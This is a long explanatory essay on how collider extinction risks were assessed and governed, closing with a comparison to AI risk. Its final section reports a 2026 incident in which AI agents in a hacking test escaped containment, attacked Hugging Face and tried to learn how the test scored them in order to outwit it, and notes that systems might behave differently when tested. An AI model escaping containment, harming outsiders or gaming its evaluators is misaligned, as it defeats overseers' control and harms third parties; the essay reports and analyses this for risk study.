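They granted for the sake of argument that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's would contain a serious error. To keep the overall risk below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of disaster if CERN's argument had failed would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴, or 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

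A limit of 1,000 expected deaths is generous beside the limits that Kent discussed. The same division shows what each of those would require.

| Limit, for a ten-year project | Highest total probability | Highest chance of disaster after a failure, if 1 argument in 1,000 fails | The same, if 1 in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expected deaths | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% | 0.01% |
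| One expected death | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kent's limit for people now alive | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the bottom row, someone who learned that the whole safety argument was worthless would still have to put the chance of disaster at no more than one in ten billion. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence except another argument.

The physicists' very small probabilities don't account for the chance that their models are wrong. Johnson reports that Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's black-hole analysis, said in a talk at Oxford that a particular white dwarf would have had a less than 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving if dangerous black holes were possible at the LHC. If the model is right, the star's survival all but rules them out. But if there is even a one in a billion chance that the model of the star is wrong, it makes no practical difference whether the figure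 is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### When a second argument helps

The obvious remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole analysis for providing this. Its arguments about evaporation, electric charge and growth work in sequence, and each is needed only if the ones before it fail. In the formula, each later argument is a reason to think that P(X | not A) is low, where A is the argument before it.

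Suppose three such arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that physicists are wrong about something on which all three depend. Then the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000, however good each argument is in other respects.

This is why Kent warned against treating theory and the cosmic-ray bounds on strangelets as independent. In informal discussions, people had suggested combining the two, but as far as he knew, nobody had published the argument. For black holes the dependence is weaker, because measurements of how charged particles slow down in matter do not depend on speculation about horizons. Some dependence remains, though, and Ord and colleagues did not estimate how much protection the layers provide.

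The most effective safeguard that Ord and colleagues found is having other people repeat the calculations. This catches slips such as confused units, but physicists who share Kelvin's theory will repeat his mistake. Ord and colleagues also recommended checking a risk model against smaller, more frequent accidents of the same kind. Astronomers can check a model of large asteroid impacts against the many small ones, but there are no small strangelet disasters to check a collider model against. The researchers' other suggestion was a "red team" to argue for the danger while a "blue team" tries to assess it neutrally.

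### The observers who are left

The most awkward problem for the collider reviewers emerged in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The cosmic-ray argument treats the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that nobody could have observed anything else. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Very few planets would last long enough for intelligent life to evolve, but any intelligent observers would live on one of those planets, see billions of years without a disaster in its past, and conclude that disasters were rare.

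This problem does not affect all the evidence equally. If strangelets were blowing up stars in distant galaxies, astronomers would still be here to see it, so the supernova bound is unaffected. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that the solar system's other planets are still there, and that if one had collapsed into a black hole or strange matter, its gravity would still reveal it. They allowed for an exception if the same event, or debris from it, had also destroyed the Earth. The Moon is close enough for this to be a real worry. These checks fail only for vacuum decay, because no signal can outrun the expanding bubble.

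For that case they needed evidence other than our own survival, so they used the date the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time between catastrophes in a given region. The chance that the region is still intact after time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times (e^4.1) as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than ours.

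Tegmark and Bostrom took a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, multiplied it by this survival factor, and calculated how surprising the Earth's late formation would be for different values of τ. They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. The result doesn't depend on how long life takes to evolve, which nobody knows, because that time affects early and late planets alike.

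Natural catastrophes of this kind therefore happen less often than about once in a billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom read the Brookhaven review as showing that such catastrophes occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would cause them, and concluded that the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent answered Tegmark and Bostrom in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005). He pointed out that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's survival factor makes sense only for a catastrophe that can ruin a region before its planets exist. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that has not formed, and a stray strangelet would probably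 have drifted away before the planet formed.

Unlike the other disasters, vacuum decay would prevent any later planet from forming inside the bubble of new vacuum, so the formation-date argument still seems to work for the disaster where it is most needed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom largely limit the argument to vacuum decay, use evidence from planets and old stars for the other disasters, and thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version.

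Kent also disputed the last step. The factor of 1,000 depends on favourable assumptions about how strangelets behave. Under cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10, which would weaken the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. To rely on 10⁻¹², one would need to show that the chance of the cautious assumptions being right was negligible even compared with 10⁻¹², and nobody had shown this. Kent also rejected their description of 10⁻¹² as "reassuringly small", since it is 1,000 times his own limit.

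Ord and colleagues present the episode as proof that experts had approved RHIC based on a flawed report. They note that the correction depends on a complicated model of planet formation, but do not mention Kent's reply when they discuss it. They also make the flaw sound more damaging than it was. It was most serious in the vacuum-decay bound, but the safety margin there was so large that the flaw hardly mattered. The reviewers had counted about 10⁴⁷ natural iron collisions over the history of the universe, or very roughly 10⁴⁶ per billion years. If those cause no more than one decay per billion years, RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions have at most about a 2 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of causing one, which is only ten times the original bound.

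### Was there a flaw at all?

Philosophers have since questioned whether survival is poor evidence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. The title refers to the part of possible history that nobody could be alive to observe.

They gave the example of a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and an eruption that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Humanity would then survive 55% of periods, made up of the 50% with no eruption and the 5% with an eruption that people lived through. Survivors would find eruptions in only 5 of every 55 periods in their records, or one in 11. The true rate is one in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

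Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it answers the wrong question. It starts from a known eruption rate and works out what survivors will find in their records. People who are trying to estimate the rate start from the records, and they also know that they have survived, which is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose they find k eruptions in n periods. If p is the unknown chance of an eruption and q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of that history is proportional to

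pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The factor qᵏ is the same for every value of p, so it does not affect the estimate of the eruption rate. The rest of the formula is the same as the one for estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, so the survivors should use the observed frequency as their estimate.

Thomas compares this with a study of people who have eaten a Mediterranean diet and reached 100. Their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy if the researcher chose them because they had reached 100, but strong evidence if he chose them at random when they were young and they all lived that long. Thomas thinks our position is closer to that of the researcher who chose at random. To show why, he imagines a Martian who was never in danger and who studies the Earth's past. She would count the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. An Earthling with the same geological records knows everything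 relevant that she knows, so he should draw the same conclusion.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar case with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. A player who keeps the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a one in 1,000 chance. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence about which gun you picked, since otherwise it would not matter which one you used next.

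The dispute is not quite over. Crisford, who calls himself extremely uncertain, found that the shadow appears if there are very many inhabited planets and one compares oneself only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history, a comparison he considered arbitrary. Thomas admits that his analysis depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, especially when those chances affect how many people will exist. Still, the roulette example is hard to answer, and treating survival as evidence seems more reasonable than ignoring it.

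If Thomas is right, the reviewers made no mistake in citing our survival as evidence of safety. He reworked Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation using the fact that no vacuum decay has reached us in 13.7 billion years. He found that τ, the average time between such catastrophes, is at least 4.5 billion years at the same 95% confidence level, while their more complicated method had given 2.5 billion. Ord and colleagues' clearest example of a flaw in a collider argument may therefore not have been a flaw, although philosophers took almost twenty years to make that case.

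### What if it has failed?

The result depends on P(X | not A), which the formula does not supply. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and P(X | not A) is also one in a thousand, a reported risk of one in a billion rises to about one in a million. If P(X | not A) is instead one in a billion, the risk does not change. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that hardly anyone has a clear idea of what value to give P(X | not A) for the LHC.

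The right value is the probability of disaster one would assign without the argument. Past experience gives little help. It would take about 2,000 harmless colliders to show with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster is below 0.15%, by the same statistics as for the inspector's bolts, and physicists have built far fewer. A low figure has to come from how speculative the feared disaster was to begin with. The LHC could destroy the Earth with a black hole only if extra dimensions exist and are a suitable size, which is a lot to assume. A flaw in the analysis of white dwarfs would not make extra dimensions any more likely to exist.

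A physicist could reasonably defend a figure below 0.15%, but she would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already used the several layers of argument to make P(not A) small, she cannot use them again to make P(X | not A) small. How the argument fails also matters. An arithmetic slip usually doesn't make the collider more dangerous, but if the theory of gravity is wrong, the machine might do things the argument ruled out. P(X | not A) averages over all such failures, weighted by how likely each is.

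Discovering a flaw in the LHC's safety assessment should change what people believe about the risk, even though, as Johnson says, a wrong assessment would not make the machine dangerous. In Ord and colleagues' example, someone who learns that the report is flawed should raise her estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is what it would have been if she had never read the report. Some flaws should worry her more because they also reveal a possible mechanism for harm. At Castle Bravo, the reaction that the designers had missed was itself a source of explosive energy. In 2001, theorists exposed a gap in an earlier argument by showing that the LHC might make black holes.

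Johnson also suggests that the upper bound on the LHC's risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed. This is correct for a strict upper bound, because the probability of catastrophe given a flawed assessment, P(X | not A), could in principle be as high as 1. But the same reasoning would give a bound of one in 100 for a new model of toaster if its safety report had a one in 100 chance of containing a serious mistake.

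### Pencils, dragons and the argument's own mistakes

Critics of Ord and colleagues complained that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that the world seems just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop it. The two tiny risks cancel, leaving no reason to avoid dropping pencils.

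Physicists at the time made a similar comparison. Nima Arkani-Hamed told The New York Times there was a minuscule probability that the LHC would make dragons that might eat us, because quantum mechanics gives almost any event some chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man. A cigarette also has some quantum chance of turning into a stick of dynamite, but that has nothing to do with whether smoking causes cancer. The LHC's critics worried about a particular process that published theories allowed, and no comparable theory predicts dragons.

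This answer works, but it means that the formula alone is not enough to decide which risks deserve attention. Someone must first judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to make the risk of acting differ from the risk of not acting. Physicists who thought stable, neutral black holes were barely more credible than dragons would say that the two risks cancel for the LHC too, since its discoveries might one day help to prevent some other catastrophe. Kent allowed that the chance of this might not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

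Small probabilities can still be believable under the formula. No one doubts lottery odds of one in many millions, because the calculation is a single short step and every draw tests its assumptions. A collider argument with 30 steps and no such tests is harder to trust.

Ord and colleagues' own argument might of course be wrong as well. They considered a pessimistic case in which there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and one should simply believe the reported one in a billion. The estimate is then

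0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still about 100 times the reported figure. They concluded that even serious doubts about their method should not move anyone's estimate by more than a factor of ten from the one it gives. But this calculation takes for granted that the method, if correct, gives one in a million. That figure came from two illustrative guesses of one in a thousand, and someone who accepts the method completely could still replace the guess for P(X | not A) with one in a million and get an answer of about two in a billion.

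## Who decided that the colliders could run?

When Brookhaven and CERN started their colliders, no public body had set a maximum acceptable probability of destroying the Earth. The laboratories' own managers chose physicists to assess the danger. Kent objected that this made the acceptable risk depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists the people in charge happened to consult.

### The reviewers and their employers

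Brookhaven belongs to the US Department of Energy, which regulates the safety of its own research. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) traces this arrangement to the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress set up after the Second World War and allowed to write its own safety rules. When Congress abolished the commission in 1974, it gave a new regulator authority over commercial nuclear power but very little over the government's own laboratories. In the 1990s, studies by that regulator recommended extending its authority to them to remove the conflict of interest, but the plan stalled. Other US agencies often step in when a pollutant or a food ingredient has a one in a million chance of killing a single person, but no such threshold applied to the department's own experiments.

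Brookhaven's director could therefore choose his panel as he liked. One of its members, Robert Jaffe, described the director's dilemma to MIT's student newspaper in August 1999, eight weeks before the panel finished its report. If the director ignored an "absurd" safety question, people would accuse the laboratory of not caring about safety. If he appointed a panel, people would conclude that there must be a problem. Jaffe may well have known enough about strange matter to call the question absurd, but he had clearly made up his mind before the review was complete.

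None of the four reviewers worked for Brookhaven, but according to the judge Richard Posner, each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for his own theoretical work. The Dar paper, which also declared RHIC safe, came from theorists at CERN, where similar experiments were due to start a few years later.

CERN relied more on its own scientists for its reviews. Its 2003 panel, which it called independent, included a CERN scientist. All five members of the 2008 group came from the laboratory's Theory Division, as Johnson points out. One of them, Mangano, wrote the black-hole analysis with Giddings. Giddings was not a CERN employee, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, compares this to a drug company putting a medicine on sale after a safety review by five of its own employees, based on research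 by one of them and a scientist about to join the firm as a visitor. He thinks that would be an enormous scandal.

### What physicists said in public and in private

Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, was one of the first in his profession to complain about how his colleagues discussed the danger. He had led the Pugwash Conferences, a disarmament organisation, and accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. In his 2000 article *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?*, which Johnson quotes at length, Calogero called the chance of a strangelet disaster tiny, but he was disturbed by a lack of candour. He had corresponded and talked privately with many physicists, some of them friends, and most seemed to him "more concerned with the public relations impact" of what anyone said than with giving the facts objectively. He added that he understood their motives.

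Those motives were partly about survival. In 1993, after spending $2 billion, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas that would have been much more powerful than the LHC. Many particle physicists lost their jobs. Mangano later told an audience in Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were desperate for a chance to close the laboratory.

Calogero named no one, and his account is only an impression. But CERN's staff later openly described a similar approach. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, not just very small. When a colleague praised John Ellis, who helped write the CERN review, for wisely avoiding the word "probability" in a 2008 talk, Ellis agreed. When Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, said that the LHC's risk was at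 most one in 50 million, the same as the Dar paper's bound for RHIC, Ellis contacted him, and Rees gave him a statement saying that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

Physicists had a reasonable motive for avoiding numbers, since many people treat an upper bound as an estimate. Johnson accepts that this is a mistake, but he points out that refusing to give a bound also spares physicists from saying what bound would be acceptable. It also makes it easier for the wording to grow stronger. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which leaves room for a small risk. In the CERN review this became "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the review provided "proof" of safety.

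In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although he said the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. He thought the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter, and he may have been right. But the collider could hardly have failed a review by people who were already sure of the answer.

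### Approval based on a first draft

Kent's most specific complaint was about the approval of RHIC. He understood that the US government had let the experiments proceed partly because of the first version of the Brookhaven review, which contained reassuring descriptions that the reviewers later withdrew. He thought the laboratory should then have asked the government for a new approval and told the press how much the safety case had changed, but as far as he knew it did neither.

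There was time for a second look at the decision, because the revised version came out on 19 May 2000 and the first collisions took place that summer. The decision would probably have been the same, since the revised bounds were stricter. But the safety case now relied mainly on theory, and an official who had read only the first version would not have known that she was trusting the theorists.

The reviews also covered a particular programme of experiments, which later changed. Brookhaven ran RHIC for longer than the planned ten years, added copper and uranium nuclei, and raised the collision rate far above the original design. Johnson found that the laboratory had done no new safety assessment by 2016. When he and a colleague asked about this, physicists there replied that earlier collisions had caused no trouble. That is weak evidence, because a strangelet might sit inside the Earth for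 years before anyone noticed it. The CERN review offers a better answer because it used RHIC's data, but it was an assessment of a different machine.

### The case for leaving it to physicists

The obvious defence of the laboratories is that nobody else could have checked the work. Ellis thought Giddings and Mangano's analysis might be too hard even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Johnson, a law professor, studied the dispute for much longer than a judge would have and still did not feel able to say which side was right. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists do research there, and most of the others know people who do. Excluding everyone with a connection might have left no one to write the review.

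The reports were also public, so outsiders could criticize them, and some did so successfully. Kent persuaded the Brookhaven reviewers to revise theirs. The Brookhaven review and the Dar paper each exposed a weakness in the other, even though both concluded that RHIC was safe. Two Harvard physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, called the strangelet question "a fair concern: one that must be raised" and then judged that the two reports had answered it. Giddings and Mangano replied to Plaga within 19 days. Kent's critique even acknowledges financial support from CERN.

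Openness lets critics find mistakes, but it doesn't require the laboratory to wait for them or answer them. Kent published his main criticisms in September 2000, when RHIC was already running, and Giddings and Mangano left one of Plaga's objections unanswered. A physicist with private doubts also had little reason to speak, because she would look foolish if nothing happened and would not live long enough to benefit if she was right.

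Physicists sometimes added that they would never endanger their own children. This is good evidence that they did not believe the danger was serious. But they had more to gain from the experiments than everyone else, so they may have been willing to accept more risk.

The case for deferring to physicists is strongest when estimating how likely a disaster is. They have no special authority on what probability of disaster should stop an experiment, because that depends on the value of the knowledge and of the lives at stake. The Brookhaven reviewers accepted this when they declined to set a limit.

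### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the alarm, sued the Department of Energy in San Francisco in 1999 over RHIC. He filed another suit in New York in 2000, but neither stopped the collider. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer, supported the first suit with an affidavit that called the Dar paper's use of supernovae "wholly faulty".

US law gave Wagner little basis for a lawsuit. As Johnson explains, people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued. The main statute allowing injury claims exempts an agency's discretionary decisions, such as how much risk to accept in an experiment. It also offers only compensation after the harm, which would not help if the experiment destroyed the world.

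CERN was even harder to sue because it is an intergovernmental organisation, and its treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from lawsuits in their courts. A plaintiff named Schröter complained to a Zurich court in 2008 that the LHC endangered her life, and the court dismissed the case because CERN was immune. Another group of opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the start-up as an emergency measure. The court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

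Schröter also sued the German government, demanding that it use its CERN membership to keep the LHC from running at full power. She lost and took the case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to hear it in 2010. It held that she had not given a coherent account of how the experiments could cause a disaster, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

Wagner and Luis Sancho, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory", sued in Hawaii in 2008. A federal law requires the US government to study the environmental effects of its major actions before it takes them, and they argued that this covered the LHC because the US had helped to pay for it. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American share in the project was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought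 it belonged in politics. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle the two men to sue, and that the US government did not control CERN.

None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe enough, and most of the rulings were about who could sue whom. The German court came closest to addressing safety, but it required the plaintiff to produce a coherent theory of disaster, which is very hard for someone who is not a physicist.

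### How a court could judge without doing the physics

Johnson thinks that courts can and should decide such cases. He found a precedent in a 1946 dispute between a Kentucky railway and a coal company whose mining might have caused a landslide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused to stop the mining because a fatal accident would have required an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court overruled him: "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

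Taken literally, that sentence would require closing the railway as well as the mine, so a court still needs a way to decide which dangers are serious. The usual methods work badly here. Expert witnesses would disagree, and Johnson notes that nearly all would fear for either their livelihoods or their lives. A judge could instead multiply the probability of disaster by the value of what would be lost and compare the result with the benefits. But even if both sides agreed that the probability was one in a trillion, the answer would depend on how the judge valued the loss.

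| Value placed on the loss | Amount | Cost of a one in a trillion risk |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at $5 million each | $3 × 10¹⁶ | $30,000 |
| Six billion people for five billion years, at $129,000 per person per year | $3.87 × 10²⁴ | About $3.9 trillion |
| Everything of value to humanity | Infinite | Infinite |

(Under the American common law of injuries, he adds, a painless death that leaves nobody behind to grieve costs nothing at all.)

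Johnson therefore proposes that the judge examine the people and the argument rather than the physics. The judge would ask how long the underlying theory had lasted and whether physicists were still revising it. She would count the steps in the argument, because each one involves a choice of assumptions and could introduce an error. She could order the laboratory to hand over documents and order its staff to testify under oath, to find out how it treated dissenters and what the reviewers stood to gain. If the answers were bad enough, she could halt the experiment without deciding whether black holes evaporate.

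Johnson later suggested another test, comparing what scientists say about the risks of their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the danger from the LHC was small enough to ignore. In the same book she argued that the financial crisis showed why regulators must consider unlikely events, and that expert economists had been short-sighted and had conflicts of interest. She admitted she did not quite know how to reconcile this with her trust in the LHC experts.

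CERN does poorly by these standards. Its reviewers had a stake in the result, their argument was long, and Ellis called the physics of microscopic black holes a fast-moving subject. Some of Johnson's other evidence is thin. At the 2008 talk, Ellis asked who in the audience thought such black holes would be stable, and joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a warning to dissenters, but it sounds more like an ordinary lecture joke.

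Johnson's method helps in deciding how much to trust a safety report, but it is less useful for deciding whether to stop an experiment, because distrust of a report is not evidence of danger. Almost any experiment at the frontier of science involves new theory and experts with a stake in the work, so a strict judge might halt nearly all of them. Johnson said that the odds of a disaster seemed very slim, and he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. A judge who used his method would still have to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable, and there is no agreed limit.

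### Limits agreed in advance

Kent proposed a way to set that limit. He wanted society to agree on acceptable bounds for the risk of catastrophe before anyone proposed to rely on them. Well before a potentially dangerous experiment, researchers would then investigate whether its risk could be shown to fall within those bounds. The debate would include experts with no stake in the outcome.

Setting the limit before the risk is calculated makes it harder to adjust the limit to fit the result. The Brookhaven reviewers calculated their bounds first and then called them comfortable, so nobody could tell what figure they would have considered too high. If a government had already set a limit of, say, 10⁻¹⁵ per year, anyone could have seen that the bounds from the Moon and the stars did not meet it. The laboratory would then have had to do more research, defend its theoretical arguments as sufficient,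 or openly ask for an exception.

Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a number. He thought policy should follow the majority's view of how much future lives matter. Until that view was known, he hoped officials would have a range of carefully argued positions to consult.

Experts with no stake might be hard to find, but not all of them would need to be particle physicists. Economists, risk analysts and members of the public can help to set a limit on risk. Checking whether a collider meets that limit does require physics, and the most practical way to do it may be with the red and blue teams that Calogero proposed and Ord and colleagues recommended eight years later. Red team members could have ties to the laboratory and still be useful, because their job would be to find mistakes.

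### What the remedy would require for AI

In 2009 Johnson listed artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might one day lead to a doomsday lawsuit. A private AI company would be easier to sue than CERN or the Department of Energy, because it has neither CERN's treaty immunity nor the federal government's protection from lawsuits. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that the harm was more than speculative, and the judge would need a standard for how much risk was too much.

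A company that wrote its own safety framework, chose its own limit and judged its own compliance would be in much the same position as the Department of Energy. Outside auditors would remove part of the conflict of interest, as an independent panel would have done at Brookhaven. But auditors can only check a company against a stated standard. If that standard only listed procedures, a company could follow them all even if no one had decided what probability of extinction is acceptable. To satisfy Kent, a framework or an audit law would have to state that probability, and people with no stake in the company would have to help set it and judge whether the evidence showed that the risk was within it.

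## How closely does AI resemble a collider?

A collider laboratory that had to keep its extinction risk below a stated limit could point to a tested theory and to billions of years of natural collisions, but an AI developer has neither. One advantage AI has over a collider is that people can learn from its smaller failures.

### No theory and no natural trials

The collider reviewers based their arguments on an accepted theory of matter. AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating extinction risk, because the theory of intelligence lacks the firm foundations of nuclear physics.

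Without a theory, nobody can rule out an AI disaster or derive one. Physicists could say exactly how a negatively charged strangelet would consume the Earth. The route from a powerful AI system to human extinction is much less definite, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses how hard it would be to kill everyone. People live in scattered places, and some depend little on modern infrastructure. A catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. The lack of a theory prevents anyone from justifying a probability of extinction as low as one in a billion, but it doesn't make extinction likely.

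Advanced AI therefore has no sound safety argument to serve as A in the argument-failure formula. This leaves only the probability of catastrophe one would assign without an argument, which was already hard to estimate for the LHC.

No natural process has tested AI either. The nearest equivalent may be the arrival of a more capable species. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used this as one of several reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of tasks. He cites an estimate that half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average across the eight is about 6%. That is hardly reassuring, but the comparison may exaggerate the danger because people design AI systems,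 whereas the large animals had no influence over what humans were like.

### Smaller failures as warnings

The disaster feared from colliders has no minor version, whereas AI companies release a long series of systems whose failures people can study.

The clearest example so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose was to find out how the test scored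 the agents so that they could outwit it.

The incident is evidence for some steps in the argument that people could lose control of AI, because the agents escaped containment, coordinated in large numbers and harmed an outside company. It is not evidence that they could have killed anyone, or that they had any goal beyond the test. The collider debate had no comparable evidence, because no experiment has found a strangelet. An incident like this should raise estimates of the risk, but it also gives people something specific to fix.

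Warnings help only if somebody acts on them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Some of the forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments can act quickly. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic.

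But an AI system, unlike a strangelet, may also respond to the people who are testing it. The agents at OpenAI were trying to work out how their evaluators judged them. A system that succeeded could perform well in tests and behave differently elsewhere, so good test results would be weaker evidence of safety. Freitas-Groff adds that killing every human by accident is difficult, and that a system pursuing a goal would be more likely to kill everyone.

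The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a global AI catastrophe would be about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly, partly because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

### Rival developers

Brookhaven's managers could have postponed RHIC, and the main drawback would have been a delay in learning about quark-gluon plasma. AI development, by contrast, is spread across competing companies and countries. A company that stops removes only its own contribution to the risk and may expect its rivals to continue. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry, and a limit on one company does not cap the total risk.

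Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies overestimate how far their situation is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called on 12 September 2026 for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed with Amodei.

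Rivalry between AI companies makes a risk limit harder to enforce, but it is not obviously a reason for the public to accept a higher total risk, since the companies can still endanger everyone even if each has a good excuse for continuing.

### What AI researchers expect

Physicists who studied the colliders put the chance of disaster at or very near zero. AI researchers give much higher estimates for their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its extinction question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a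 mean of 16.2%, with the mean raised by some very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median on the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

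These figures may not reflect the views of AI researchers as a whole. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations got a reply, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its sample. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about existing problems.

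The question's wording is a bigger problem for any comparison with colliders, because a researcher who expected AI to permanently take power from humans without killing them could reasonably give a high answer. The question also set no deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more specifically about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Extinction should be less likely, because it is more extreme.

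Individual estimates vary even more. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" in a post quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The table compares his estimate with others from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

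| Person | Estimate | Outcome and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | Under 0.01% | "Doom", no period given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no period given | SMARTmania |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | L.A. Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction, no period given | Axios |
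| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no period given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
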